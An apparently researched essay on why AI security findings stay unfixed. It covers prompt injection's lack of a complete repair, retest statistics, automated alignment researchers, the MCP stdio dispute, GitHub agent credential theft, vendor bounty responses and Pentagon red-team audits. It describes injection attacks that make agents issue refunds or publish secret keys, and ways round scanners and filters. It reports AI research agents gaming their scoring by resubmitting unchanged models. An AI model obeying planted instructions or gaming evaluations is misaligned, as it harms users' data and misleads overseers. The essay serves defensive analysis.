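David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection because many security staff assume the two are alike. A database distinguishes between a command and the data the command works on, and parameterised queries enforce the distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it receives the operator's instructions, the customer's question and the delivery note as one sequence and predicts what text should come next. Filters, training and labels are all attempts to add the missing distinction.

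He borrows an older security term, "confused deputy", for a privileged program that is tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete repair, and whoever owns the risk has to manage what remains. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop it.

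Two weeks later, OpenAI similarly wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams against people. OpenAI is more hopeful about reducing the risk through repeated attack and repair, whereas David C puts more emphasis on limiting what the system can do. This is partly because OpenAI sells an agent whose appeal is that it can do many things for its user, though OpenAI also advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need.

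The problem extends beyond prompt injection. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work which found that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will make the model produce it. Training can make that prompt harder to find but can't rule it out. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers have typically found ways around defences that once worked.

Sinha and colleagues therefore propose recording a weakness with no known fix as a class. Conventional security already does this. A public list called CWE describes types of weakness, while each CVE entry describes one occurrence in one product. There are also a few classes that security engineers cannot eliminate. Spectre is a family of flaws in the design of modern processors, and the protocol that routes traffic between networks on the internet is insecure but too widespread to replace. In such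 cases the industry patches the specific attacks it knows about, makes others harder to carry out and adds layers of defence.

Under this scheme, the support company would keep two records. The first, "The assistant follows instructions in order data", would stay open as long as the assistant reads order data, and an owner would review it. The second, "A delivery note can trigger a refund", would close once the refund tool is gone. If the company kept only the second record, the repair would look finished when it isn't, and if it kept only the first, its staff could never close anything and might stop trying.

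A flaw that Willison describes in Microsoft's Copilot for Word belongs to such a class. Håkon Måløy discovered that hidden instructions could spread from one document to the next, and he gave Microsoft 144 days before publishing. Willison writes that by then there was still no mitigation for the full class of attack. More time might not have produced a complete repair, so the number of days the flaw stayed open doesn't necessarily indicate neglect.

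In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack on its browser agent in 129 scenarios, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But in a broader set of attacks from Gray Swan, a security firm, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) argues that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. Opus 5 has a very good record so far, but not the kind of guarantee that parameterised queries gave developers against SQL injection.

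### Raising the attacker's cost

A good record in testing may be enough for many products. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on Microsoft's tests of more than 100 products to argue that no system is foolproof and that defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They recommend break-fix cycles, in which a team attacks the system, repairs what it finds and attacks again until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft used this method on its Phi-3 language models.

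Suppose each attempt at the refund attack costs the attacker $2 in time and a refund is worth $40. At a success rate of 30%, the attacker spends about $7 per refund and makes a profit of about $33. If repairs cut the rate to 1%, each refund costs the attacker $200, so the attack is unprofitable even though the flaw remains. Capping refunds at $5 would also have made the attack unprofitable, without any change to the model. Failed attempts can also reveal an attack, and David C recommends logging them because attackers usually need several tries to refine one.

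The calculation depends heavily on each attempt costing $2. If an attacker automates the attempts for two cents each, a $40 refund takes an average of $2 to obtain at a 1% success rate. To make the attack unprofitable, the company would have to push the rate below 0.05% or limit how often anyone can try. An attacker may also find better wording that returns the success rate to its level before the repair.

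Bullwinkel and colleagues don't measure how much a break-fix cycle raises an attacker's cost. They base their claim on experience and on a comparison with buffer overflows, a memory flaw that was widespread in the early 2000s and that layered defences have since largely contained. They expect prompt injections to follow the same course. David C draws a more pessimistic forecast from the same history, because defences against buffer overflows rely on a computer's ability to separate data from instructions in its memory, which a language model lacks. He also notes that SQL injection became rare only after a decade of break-ins.

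Measurements so far support Microsoft's view of repeated repair for some suppliers. On Gray Swan's test, the success rate of attacks within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. OpenAI's rate barely changed between generations, from 20.8% for GPT-5.5 to 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Schneier on Security. Repeated repair can work, but a new release doesn't automatically bring much improvement.

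### Cheaper repair by automated researchers

Repairing a flaw through training is slow partly because researchers have to invent each method, try it and check what else it changed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this work. Two of the researchers work for Anthropic or receive funding through its fellowship, and the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models.

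The team chose ten failures, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and deception. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for use of test data or answers copied from a stronger model. Each method then got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests and disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. The agents saw one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

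The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60 to 80 out of 100 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The team combined the results of the tests using a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any single test shows no improvement, so an agent couldn't win by excelling at one test and neglecting the others.

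For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on an extra test that the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of the originals, and mostly persisted in simulated conversations. For comparison, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

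Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour, and they paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, and one person working for eight hours costs $1,200. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would still cost a laboratory less than paying one researcher for a day. These figures exclude computing for the training runs. The team acknowledges that the contest wasn't quite fair, because the people submitted ideas without being able to test and revise them, while the agents could keep the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

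These repairs are also partial. In follow-up runs on sycophancy, a model's habit of giving in to a user's mistaken belief, the complete system closed 23% to 29% of the gap. When the agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't generalise. A red-team finding typically consists of a few conversations that show one problem, so somebody would have to turn it into several different tests before the agents could work on it. Chen and colleagues propose building a tool to do that.

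In a test closer to commercial practice, the team asked Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on a safety audit to 65%. The version that Anthropic released after full training scored 72%. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to guide its repairs, so the 65% may overstate the improvement.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a different problem. Where people cannot easily judge whether safety research is right, automated researchers could produce convincing work with unnoticed errors, leaving a laboratory confident in a repair that had failed. Chen and colleagues avoid much of this danger by choosing failures that public tests can measure. Their results suggest that well-measured flaws will become cheap to reduce, at least for organisations that hold the model, but offer less help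 with flaws that nobody knows how to measure.

### Checking a repair when the attack works only sometimes

The refund attack works only 30% of the time, so a retest with a single attempt will probably miss it. A company that fails the retest can ask for another. If it requests up to three retests, it has a 97% chance of passing one, even if it has changed nothing.

The automated researchers discovered the same method. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 submissions, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Testers can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance and counting all of them.

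If an attack succeeds with probability p on each attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually look for the value of p at which that chance is 5%. Any higher rate would produce at least one success in more than 95% of tests of n attempts. For more than a few dozen attempts, this value is close to 3 ÷ n.

| Attempts, all of them failures | Highest success rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Chance that an attack with a 1% rate would have succeeded at least once |
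|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 20 | 14% | 18% |
| 100 | 3% | 63% |
| 300 | 1% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Over 99.9% |

If an attack fails in all of 100 attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 attempts with no successes. If one of the 300 succeeds, the plausible upper limit rises to about 1.6%, and testers need about 470 attempts in total, with no further success, to bring it back below 1%.

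A company that only wants to know whether a repair had any effect needs fewer attempts. If the repair changed nothing, an attack that works 30% of the time would almost certainly succeed at least once in nine attempts. But the 30% comes from 6 successes in 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%. At 12%, the same check would take 24 attempts.

Automation makes 300 attempts practical when a program can send the prompt and recognise success, as it could with refunds. Running that many is harder when a person has to judge each result. To check an image generator for gender bias, Bullwinkel and colleagues had it draw each scene 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Automated judges also make mistakes. Anthropic calculated that rerunning its grader with corrections would have changed 0.26% of the results in its public demonstration. That hardly matters for an attack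 that works 30% of the time, but it could distort the measurement of one that works 0.3% of the time.

The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which isn't true of real attacks. On Gray Swan's test, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 3.1% chance, 15 attempts would succeed at least once 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results with a wider gap. A single attempt worked 4.7% of the time, which would imply near-certain success within 100 attempts, but only 63% of attacks succeeded. The likely reason is that these averages combine attacks that work quickly with others that almost never work.

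A good retest repeats the original attack many times, then tries different wordings and different places where the assistant reads text. The variations are needed because repeating one sentence 300 times tests that sentence thoroughly but reveals little about the next one an attacker might try.

The test results for Claude's coding agent depended heavily on the choice of attacks. Willison reports that a testing firm commissioned by Anthropic made 720 attempts to attack it, and all failed. By the formula, the success rate for such attacks is probably below 0.4%. But the attempts covered only 72 scenarios, and if success depends mainly on the scenario, up to 4% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger announced an attack that he said worked 80% of the time. One of Willison's readers objected that it wasn't really prompt injection,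 since the model never obeyed a malicious instruction, and Willison agreed. Both results can be correct, because the firm had tested a different kind of attack.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found one serious flaw in 198,000 attempts on the production system. At the oldest system's rate, they would have expected between three and four, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The newest system may well be the most robust, but this count alone isn't enough to show it.

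A retest should also include ordinary requests, to find out what the repair broke. Refusals of such requests are often so rare that measuring them takes thousands of conversations, so Anthropic eventually measured its production system on a month of real traffic.

### Why a model update can reopen a finding

A retest that finds no flaw applies only to the model version and configuration that were tested. If a supplier later replaces the model, the company's instructions and filters stay the same, but they now protect a model that the retest didn't cover.

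The change can be large even within one model family. On Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, according to Schneier on Security. A company that moved its assistant from Sol to Luna would face more than twice the risk without changing its own code. Settings also matter. With safeguards on, attacks on the Opus 4.8 browser agent succeeded in 0.5% of attempts when it reasoned at length before acting and in none when it didn't, VentureBeat reports.

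A more capable model isn't always safer. In Microsoft's tests of Phi-3, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger models generally followed users' instructions better, which they suggest can also make a model easier to jailbreak. Larger models can also understand disguised requests that smaller ones can't, so an attack that failed in an old retest might work after an upgrade.

Repairs inside the model are the most vulnerable to later changes in the model. The probe in Anthropic's production filter reads the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A new model represents things differently inside, so Anthropic would have to train a new probe for it. Further training can also undo a repair made by earlier training. Chen and colleagues warn that reducing one failure can worsen another, and they did not test whether their repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

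A company can guard against this by storing the attacks from each closed finding and rerunning them whenever the model or its settings change. At 300 attempts each, the support company's 13 high-risk findings would need 3,900 attempts per update, which is practical only if a program can run and score them. Repairs outside the model need much less retesting. For example, if ordinary code decides who gets a refund, replacing the model doesn't change the decision.

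## Who is responsible for the repair, and when vendors decline

The people who receive a finding often can't make the repair that would work best. In the support-assistant example, the company built the assistant itself on a rented model. If it had bought the assistant from a software vendor instead, the refund flaw would involve four parties: the laboratory that trained the model, the makers of the software that links the model to the order and payment systems, the vendor that assembled the product, and the company that put it on its website.

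The testers report the flaw to the company that hired them. The company could switch refunds off, but it bought the assistant partly for the refunds, so it forwards the finding to the vendor. The flaw then stays open, although every reply the company gets is accurate. The vendor's engineers say that their code worked as written and that the model made the mistake. The laboratory says that no model reliably ignores instructions hidden in text, and that nobody should let a delivery note trigger a refund. The makers of the connecting software say that their product only carries messages.

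Each of four parties could fairly be assigned the repair. The laboratory can retrain the model, the makers of the connecting software can offer a way to mark the source of each piece of text, the vendor can redesign the refund process, and the company can cap refunds.

Cobalt's Gunter Ollmann says that security teams often cannot fix the model themselves, which is true of the refund flaw. But that doesn't excuse leaving the flaw open, because the vendor or the company could stop the losses without changing the model. Passing the finding along does more damage when the best place to fix a flaw is in code that neither of them controls. The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns connecting software.

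### A command that runs before anyone checks it

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, created by Anthropic, for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. A developer who wants the support assistant to read order records can install an MCP server, a program that provides access to them, and the assistant connects to it as a client. Most developers use software development kits (SDKs), which contain ready-made code for both servers and clients. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million SDK downloads a month.

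One way to connect is stdio, short for standard input and output. The client starts the server as a separate program on the same machine, and the two exchange messages directly. The command to start the server usually comes from a configuration file or a settings page. The SDK passes this command to the operating system, which runs it. The two programs attempt a handshake only after that, to confirm that the new one is an MCP server. If someone has entered a command that sends a copy of the order database to a stranger, the handshake fails and the client reports an error, but the command has already sent the copy.

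This is harmless on a developer's own laptop, because anyone who can edit the configuration there could type the same command by hand. The Agentic AI Foundation says in its guide to the protocol's 2026 revision that MCP's designers originally had such a setting in mind, with one application talking to a local program. It becomes dangerous when a web application lets its users add MCP servers. Suppose another of the support assistant's 13 high-risk findings concerns a settings page that allows this. A tester logs in as a junior support worker and enters an arbitrary command, which the company's server runs without involving the model.

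OX Security, which sells software-security tools, found this flaw in multiple products. It contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report*, which quotes the replies OX received. Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports that OX published its research on 15 April.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* sorts the attacks into four families:

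- An attacker enters a command on a settings page, in some products without logging in.
- An attacker gets a forbidden command past a filter by attaching it to a permitted one.
- Prompt injection leads a coding assistant to add a malicious server to its own configuration.
- A settings page offers only web connections, but an attacker alters the request that the page sends and asks for stdio.

The firm also tested MCP registries, the catalogues from which developers install servers. Nine of 11 accepted a malicious trial entry.

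OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download figure is a poor measure of risk. The counts that flyingpenguin repeats are 73 million for Anthropic's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. LiteLLM and FastMCP depend on the SDK, so installing either may also download the SDK and be counted twice. Many of the downloads also went to developers who never gave untrusted users access to the configuration.

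OX found 7,374 servers through Shodan, a search engine for machines connected to the internet. That count is more reliable than the 200,000 figure, which is an extrapolation, but it is less than 4% as large. OX also ran commands on six live commercial platforms and obtained a series of CVEs for separate products, which is more convincing evidence than either number.

### Anthropic's reasons and OX's proposals

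Anthropic told OX Security that running the command was "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that the design "does represent a secure default", as quoted by flyingpenguin. OX Security says Anthropic called the behaviour "expected", held developers responsible for checking input, and did not object to publication. After the initial report, Anthropic updated its security guidance to recommend that developers use stdio adapters "with caution", but it did not change the code.

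Other organisations responded similarly. OX Security names 13 projects and products whose makers declined its findings, including software from Amazon, NVIDIA, Google and GitHub. LangChain, which makes a widely used framework for AI applications, replied that application developers must check input from untrusted sources. FastMCP's makers wrote, "We don't consider this a vulnerability." Some makers argued that their product runs commands inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps an attacker away from other users' data. OX accepts this but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or relay traffic.

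There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's refusal. According to the security policy of the Model Context Protocol project, a malicious stdio server can already execute code simply because someone has started it, and the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox". Similarly, ARMO, another security firm, considers stdio no more dangerous than `git clone` or `npm install`, which developers use every day to fetch other people's code, as Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports. bdtechtalks's *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* also explains the argument that a universal standard should put few limits on what developers can build. The common complaint that MCP executes first and validates later is partly unfair, since a program has to be running before it can answer a handshake.

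In most of OX's cases, however, the attacker is a third party who reaches the client through a web page or a poisoned document, not the laptop user this argument describes. Under Anthropic's position, whoever builds the application has to keep the attacker out.

The developers of Flowise, a tool for building AI applications, tried filtering by permitting only a few commands and removing special characters. OX got past the filter in one step by using `npx`, a permitted program with an option that runs any command it receives. According to flyingpenguin, whose author promotes his own security tool for MCP, this proves that developers can't solve the problem by filtering.

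The Flowise case also weakens one of OX's own proposals. OX asked Anthropic for four changes:

- The SDK would start only servers described in a prepared manifest.
- It would block high-risk programs by default, using a list of permitted commands.
- Developers would have to switch on a "dangerous mode" before using commands whose arguments can vary.
- Marketplaces would require manifests signed by verified developers.

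A list of permitted commands in the SDK would fail just as Flowise's did if it included `npx`, and leaving `npx` out would presumably break products that rely on it. Developers would still have to decide when the dangerous mode is safe to use, because the SDK receives only a finished command, with no indication of whether a developer wrote it or a stranger typed it. Manifests would probably protect more products, but someone would have to write and check them. Each downstream project would have to adopt the new version of the SDK before it was protected, although OX Security claims that a single change would "instantly" protect them all.

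Anthropic may be right that application developers made these mistakes, but a safer default in its SDK would probably have prevented many of them. OX's original table lists ten affected products, and its advisory adds five cases that other researchers had reported separately in 2025 and 2026. So many teams making the same mistake with the same SDK suggests that guidance alone doesn't work well. Patch Day Alert accepts that ARMO's argument has technical substance but calls it "practically irrelevant", largely for this reason. It adds that the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative also regards the flaw as systemic.

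### Repairs further down the chain

After Anthropic declined, OX reported the flaw to individual projects, making more than 30 disclosures. Of the ten products in its original table, three are marked "patched", one has a warning, and the other six are marked only "reported".

A flaw described as "patched" may not be fully fixed. DocsGPT's developers fixed the service they host, but OX Security lists the latest downloadable version as affected, so companies that run their own copy may still have the flaw. Upsonic's developers chose to warn users about running arbitrary commands, which leaves customers to decide whether to run them.

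For some products, customers may not know whether a repair exists. *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* lists the patch status of Langchain-Chatchat as unconfirmed and advises companies to isolate it from the machine it runs on. OX Security recommends keeping sensitive services off the public internet and disabling any product without a fixed version until one appears. The support company could follow that advice in an afternoon by blocking access to the settings page, but this would only mitigate a flaw that its vendor or the makers of the SDK could have removed.

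MCP's largest revision so far, released on 28 July 2026, did not settle the dispute. The maintainers deprecated three features and an older web transport, but not stdio, according to the announcement on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. They did tighten other rules. For example, clients must tie stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them and never reuse them with another (changelog of the Model Context Protocol specification, 2026).

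Kale builds agent systems that connect to business software through MCP. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026), he argues that the revision shifts enforcement from the protocol to companies' own endpoints and developers. The credential rule fits his description, since it protects users only if each client's developers implement it correctly.

### Three bounties and no public warning

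Anthropic denied that OX had found a vulnerability. In another 2026 case, Anthropic, Google and GitHub all paid for reports of a flaw, but none issued a public advisory.

The flaw affected AI agents that work on GitHub, a website where developers store and review code. Outsiders can propose a change to a project through a pull request or describe a problem in an issue. Some projects have an AI agent that reads these texts automatically, often in an environment that also holds the project's passwords and access keys. Security researcher Aonan Guan put instructions in the text, and the agents published the keys on GitHub, where he could read them. He started with Anthropic's agent and extended the attacks to two others with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes the attacks. Lyons (2026) first reported them for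 The Register in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*.

| Agent | Where the attacker writes | Bounty | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | The title of a pull request | $100 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | The title of an issue and the comments under it | $1,337 | Accepted the report and credited the researchers |
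| Copilot Agent (GitHub, owned by Microsoft) | An invisible comment inside an issue | $500 | Closed the report, then reopened it and called the problem an architectural limitation |

Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could steal credentials, and he showed that it could. The company raised the flaw's severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid him $100 in November. It also blocked `ps`, the command he had used to read the keys, but Guan points out that an attacker can still get the same information by reading certain system files. Anthropic now warns in its documentation that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that projects should use it only on pull requests they trust. The warning shifts responsibility to customers, even though they install a security reviewer partly because they don't fully trust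 incoming code.

GitHub had more defences. It removed secrets from the environment in which the agent ran commands, scanned the agent's uploads for credentials, and restricted its network access with a firewall. Guan read the secrets from a neighbouring program that still had them, encoded them so that the scanner didn't recognise them, and had the agent upload them to GitHub itself, which the firewall allowed.

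GitHub initially closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from the product's own code, and GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. GitHub described the exposure as a known consequence of the current design and said it was exploring further restrictions, so it resolved the report before it had finished deciding how to change the product. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* states that all three vendors "patched quietly", which seems to overstate the fixes, given GitHub's reply and the gap in Anthropic's block.

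None of the three vendors assigned a CVE, published an advisory, or answered The Register's questions. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned a vulnerable version, so their projects would keep using it until someone changed the setting. Security scanners commonly look for CVEs, so without one they would probably not alert those users. Copilot's agent runs on GitHub's own machines, so GitHub can change it for everyone at once. But customers would still need a warning to look for past attacks and replace stolen keys, especially since an attacker can restore an innocent title and delete the agent's comment afterwards.

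The number of exposed projects may be modest. By default, GitHub doesn't give secrets to automated jobs triggered by pull requests from outside copies of a project, so a project is exposed only if its owners granted that access. Guan acknowledges this but notes that some owners do. Anthropic and Google can therefore argue that part of the risk came from their customers' settings. That would have been a good reason to publish an advisory, since customers who knew about the risk could have changed those settings.

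### How the rules decide what counts as a flaw

A severity score reflects what an attacker could do, while a bounty payment depends on how the company has defined its programme, so a flaw scored 9.4 can earn $100. *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* links the low sum to the scope of Anthropic's programme, which treats flaws in agent tools separately from flaws in model safety. A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a low-paying category may reasonably look elsewhere afterwards.

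A bounty's scope can also exclude code that others are likely to copy. According to a notice in the Model Context Protocol repository of example servers, Anthropic's bounty covers only the SDKs it maintains. Excluding the examples makes sense because they teach developers how to build servers and aren't intended for commercial use. But a developer may copy a flaw from an example into a real product, and the bounty doesn't reward researchers for finding it first.

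The MCP project's general vulnerability policy covers problems such as leaked access tokens, login bypasses, and access to another customer's data, and it lists intentional behaviours that do not count. When a report about one SDK qualifies, the maintainers check whether the other SDKs share the flaw, so that they can publish the repairs together. OX wanted a coordinated repair of roughly this kind. It didn't get one because Anthropic considered the behaviour intentional, so a disagreement over what counts as a vulnerability determined whether any repair work was done.

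Vendors may also decline a repair when the user has to approve the action. OX Security found that prompt injection could lead several coding assistants to change their own MCP configuration. Windsurf made the change without asking the user, and that flaw received a CVE. The other assistants ask for at least one approval, so their makers consider the change the user's decision. Cursor's makers gave this reason for not changing the behaviour.

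*200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* objects that the approval screens don't show that accepting the edit will run a command. Users can hardly consent to a command they don't know about. Even a clear screen might not help much, because few of Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command.

### When declining a report is reasonable

Vendors receive many reports that show only that a model followed a hidden instruction. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a laboratory may learn little from another wording that works. If a tester hides an instruction in a delivery note and gets a support assistant to answer in rhyme, the attack has worked, but nobody has gained money, data or access. Publishing an advisory for each such case would make it harder to notice the few that require action.

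Johann Rehberger's daily reports on flaws in AI tools, published in August 2025 and summarised in Willison's *The Summer of Johann*, are more useful because they describe what an attacker would gain. One shows how a sentence on a web page could lead OpenHands, a coding agent, to install malware presented as a support tool. Rehberger had used the same attack on Anthropic's Claude Computer Use in October 2024, but publicity about that flaw had not protected OpenHands users ten months later.

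The following day's report concerned Claude Code, which asks the user to approve most commands. Anthropic had pre-approved a few, including `ping` and `nslookup`, which an attacker could use to send out private data hidden in requests for internet addresses. Because Anthropic had chosen these exceptions itself, it could not attribute the risk to a permission the user had granted.

A third report described how an attacker could trick Copilot into editing a configuration file and then run commands on the user's computer. That flaw has a CVE, but Guan's later attack on Copilot's agent does not, possibly because the agent runs on GitHub's machines and customers have no update to install. The reason can't be that the second flaw was harmless, since Guan used it to obtain four types of working credentials.

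The support company can use this distinction when it reports the refund flaw to its vendor. It can write that any customer can approve their own refund, and attach the payment records, so that the vendor has to explain why its product allows this. If it instead writes that the model follows instructions in delivery notes, the vendor can reply that all language models have this weakness.

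## Why organisations shelve findings they could act on

Some open findings don't depend on a vendor. The support company could cap refunds in an afternoon, and Cobalt's customers could have removed the SQL injections from their own code. When an organisation has the report, the access and the skills to fix a finding but doesn't, the reason is usually how it makes decisions.

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 red-teaming practitioners in China, including testers inside technology companies, contractors, engineers who tested on the side, a product manager and five university researchers.

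### What the testers described

Testing usually came late. Ren and colleagues count 11 interviewees who tested after developers had built the software and four who tested just before its public release. At that stage a serious finding threatens the schedule. One contractor said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that the testers should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. The blue team defends the system and often includes the developers who built it. On a government project this contractor worked on, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers. Another interviewee's red team consisted of four part-time interns.

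A second contractor tested weather-prediction software. His team got into the back end, paused sensors that fed the AI system and generated false disaster reports. The managers at first liked the false reports, which they thought could promote the product on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The flaw was in the system's architecture, and the defenders had no way to fix it.

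Managers could also discourage testers from checking old repairs. One told his testers to use their imagination and skip any attack already documented online, reasoning that the engineers would have fixed it. Such testing would miss any documented attack that the engineers had not fixed.

An engineer at an e-commerce company said her company deliberately put shareholders first because safety violations were common in the industry and regulators were unlikely to single it out. She said it aimed to be the "second least" compliant company.

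Ren and colleagues sort such accounts into three patterns. In "resistance", the organisation refuses to make the changes a finding requires. In "inertia", its habits keep testers from finding much. In "mediocracy", it fixes only the worst problems. The hint about letting the blue team win could fit either of the first two, since a tester who holds back may never record the finding that managers would have resisted.

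These interviews show that such pressures exist, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited through social networks and then asked interviewees to suggest others, which tends to produce people who know one another. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and the oldest was 35. The most vivid stories come from two contractors, and the managers they describe had no chance to reply. The researchers also didn't count how many findings each organisation repaired. Some details are particular to China, such as the lists of forbidden terms that government agencies help to compile. Junior testers and late tests are probably a problem in other countries too, but confirming that would take a similar study elsewhere.

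### The Pentagon's two audits

The US Defense Department has a longer record of the same problem. It runs cyber red teams (ten in September 2019) that attack military networks and weapon systems as an enemy would. In December 2012, the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, concluded that the services, commands and agencies did not effectively correct the flaws these teams found and failed to track them in a "plan of action and milestones", a required list of open flaws with steps and dates for fixing them. The audited organisations agreed with every recommendation.

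Seven years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020) found much the same. According to the published summary, the organisations mitigated some flaws, partly mitigated others and left others alone, but the inspector general redacted the totals. The only remaining figure covers a single command, Southern Command, which is responsible for Central and South America and the Caribbean. When auditors asked, it sent evidence of mitigation efforts for 19 of 41 vulnerabilities (46%).

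The audit's explanation is more mundane than the concealment that Defense One's headline suggests, *Stop Hiding Vulnerabilities Found By Red Teams, Joint Staff to Tell Military*. The table pairs each cause the auditors gave with a rule from the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), an instruction the department wrote partly in response to the audit.

| Cause given in 2020 | Rule since January 2024 |
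|---|---|
| Nobody assessed what a flaw could do to the mission | Each organisation must have a process for assessing the impact of flaws |
| Nobody prioritised resources for repair | That process must also prioritise funding for repairs of high-risk flaws |
| Results did not reach the people who could act | Reports must go to everyone responsible for corrective action |
| Nobody had to make sure that repairs happened | One senior security official per organisation tracks findings, and US Cyber Command oversees the reporting |
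| Nothing held organisations to account | Each must report whether it accepted, mitigated or remediated every finding, and plan how and when to correct it |

The instruction took effect nearly four years after the second audit and eleven after the first. It sets no fixed time limit for repairs and no penalty for missing a planned date.

The DoD has been slow to carry out the auditors' recommendations. The auditors made 14 in 2020. They closed one immediately and called the other 13 "resolved", meaning that managers had agreed on what to do but had not finished the work. Four are still open in the federal government's public listing of recommendations from the DoD Office of Inspector General. Three of these concern the number of red teams, their training standards and their tools. The fourth is for Southern Command to rank its unmitigated flaws by risk, fix the serious ones and schedule the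 rest.

Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber red teams get clearer roles, governance* (2024) reports that the instruction closed gaps in how the department governs its red teams. That seems right for the written rules, since the recommendations on tracking and funding are no longer listed as open. But an organisation can track flaws as the rules require without repairing any of them, so only new counts of repaired and unrepaired flaws would show whether the rules worked.

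Organisations can leave auditors' recommendations open for as long as testers' findings. By August 2020 the DoD had closed 197 of 656 cybersecurity recommendations, or 30%, according to a later summary by its Office of Inspector General. Some of the 459 still open dated from 2011. Others were only weeks or months old, so the low closure rate partly reflects how recent they were, which may also be true of Cobalt's data.

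In 2018, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that testers routinely found critical flaws in weapon systems under development. Officials in charge of those programmes nonetheless believed their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, describes an example from the same investigation. A programme had corrected only one of 20 flaws found in an earlier assessment, and the next test team used uncorrected flaws to take control of the system. Officials said they had identified a solution but nobody had implemented it, which they blamed on contractor error.

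The Pentagon has no shareholders and no rival about to release a competing product, yet it left findings open for years, so commercial pressure can't be the only reason organisations shelve them. However, GAO's examples don't show what share of findings the department fixed, and many of the flaws were ordinary ones, such as poor password management.

### Expensive repairs and missing owners

Late testing makes a repair more expensive. The company can move refund decisions into ordinary code by changing a diagram before the support assistant is built, but afterwards the same change takes weeks of engineering, new tests and new instructions for staff. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for weapons testing, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that cyber flaws found early are "significantly cheaper and easier to mitigate", though it gives no figure. Majumdar and colleagues argue that testing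 a finished product misses the purpose of red teaming. They want a red team to question a project at its inception, including whether it needs AI at all. For the support company, this might have meant asking why a language model should decide on refunds.

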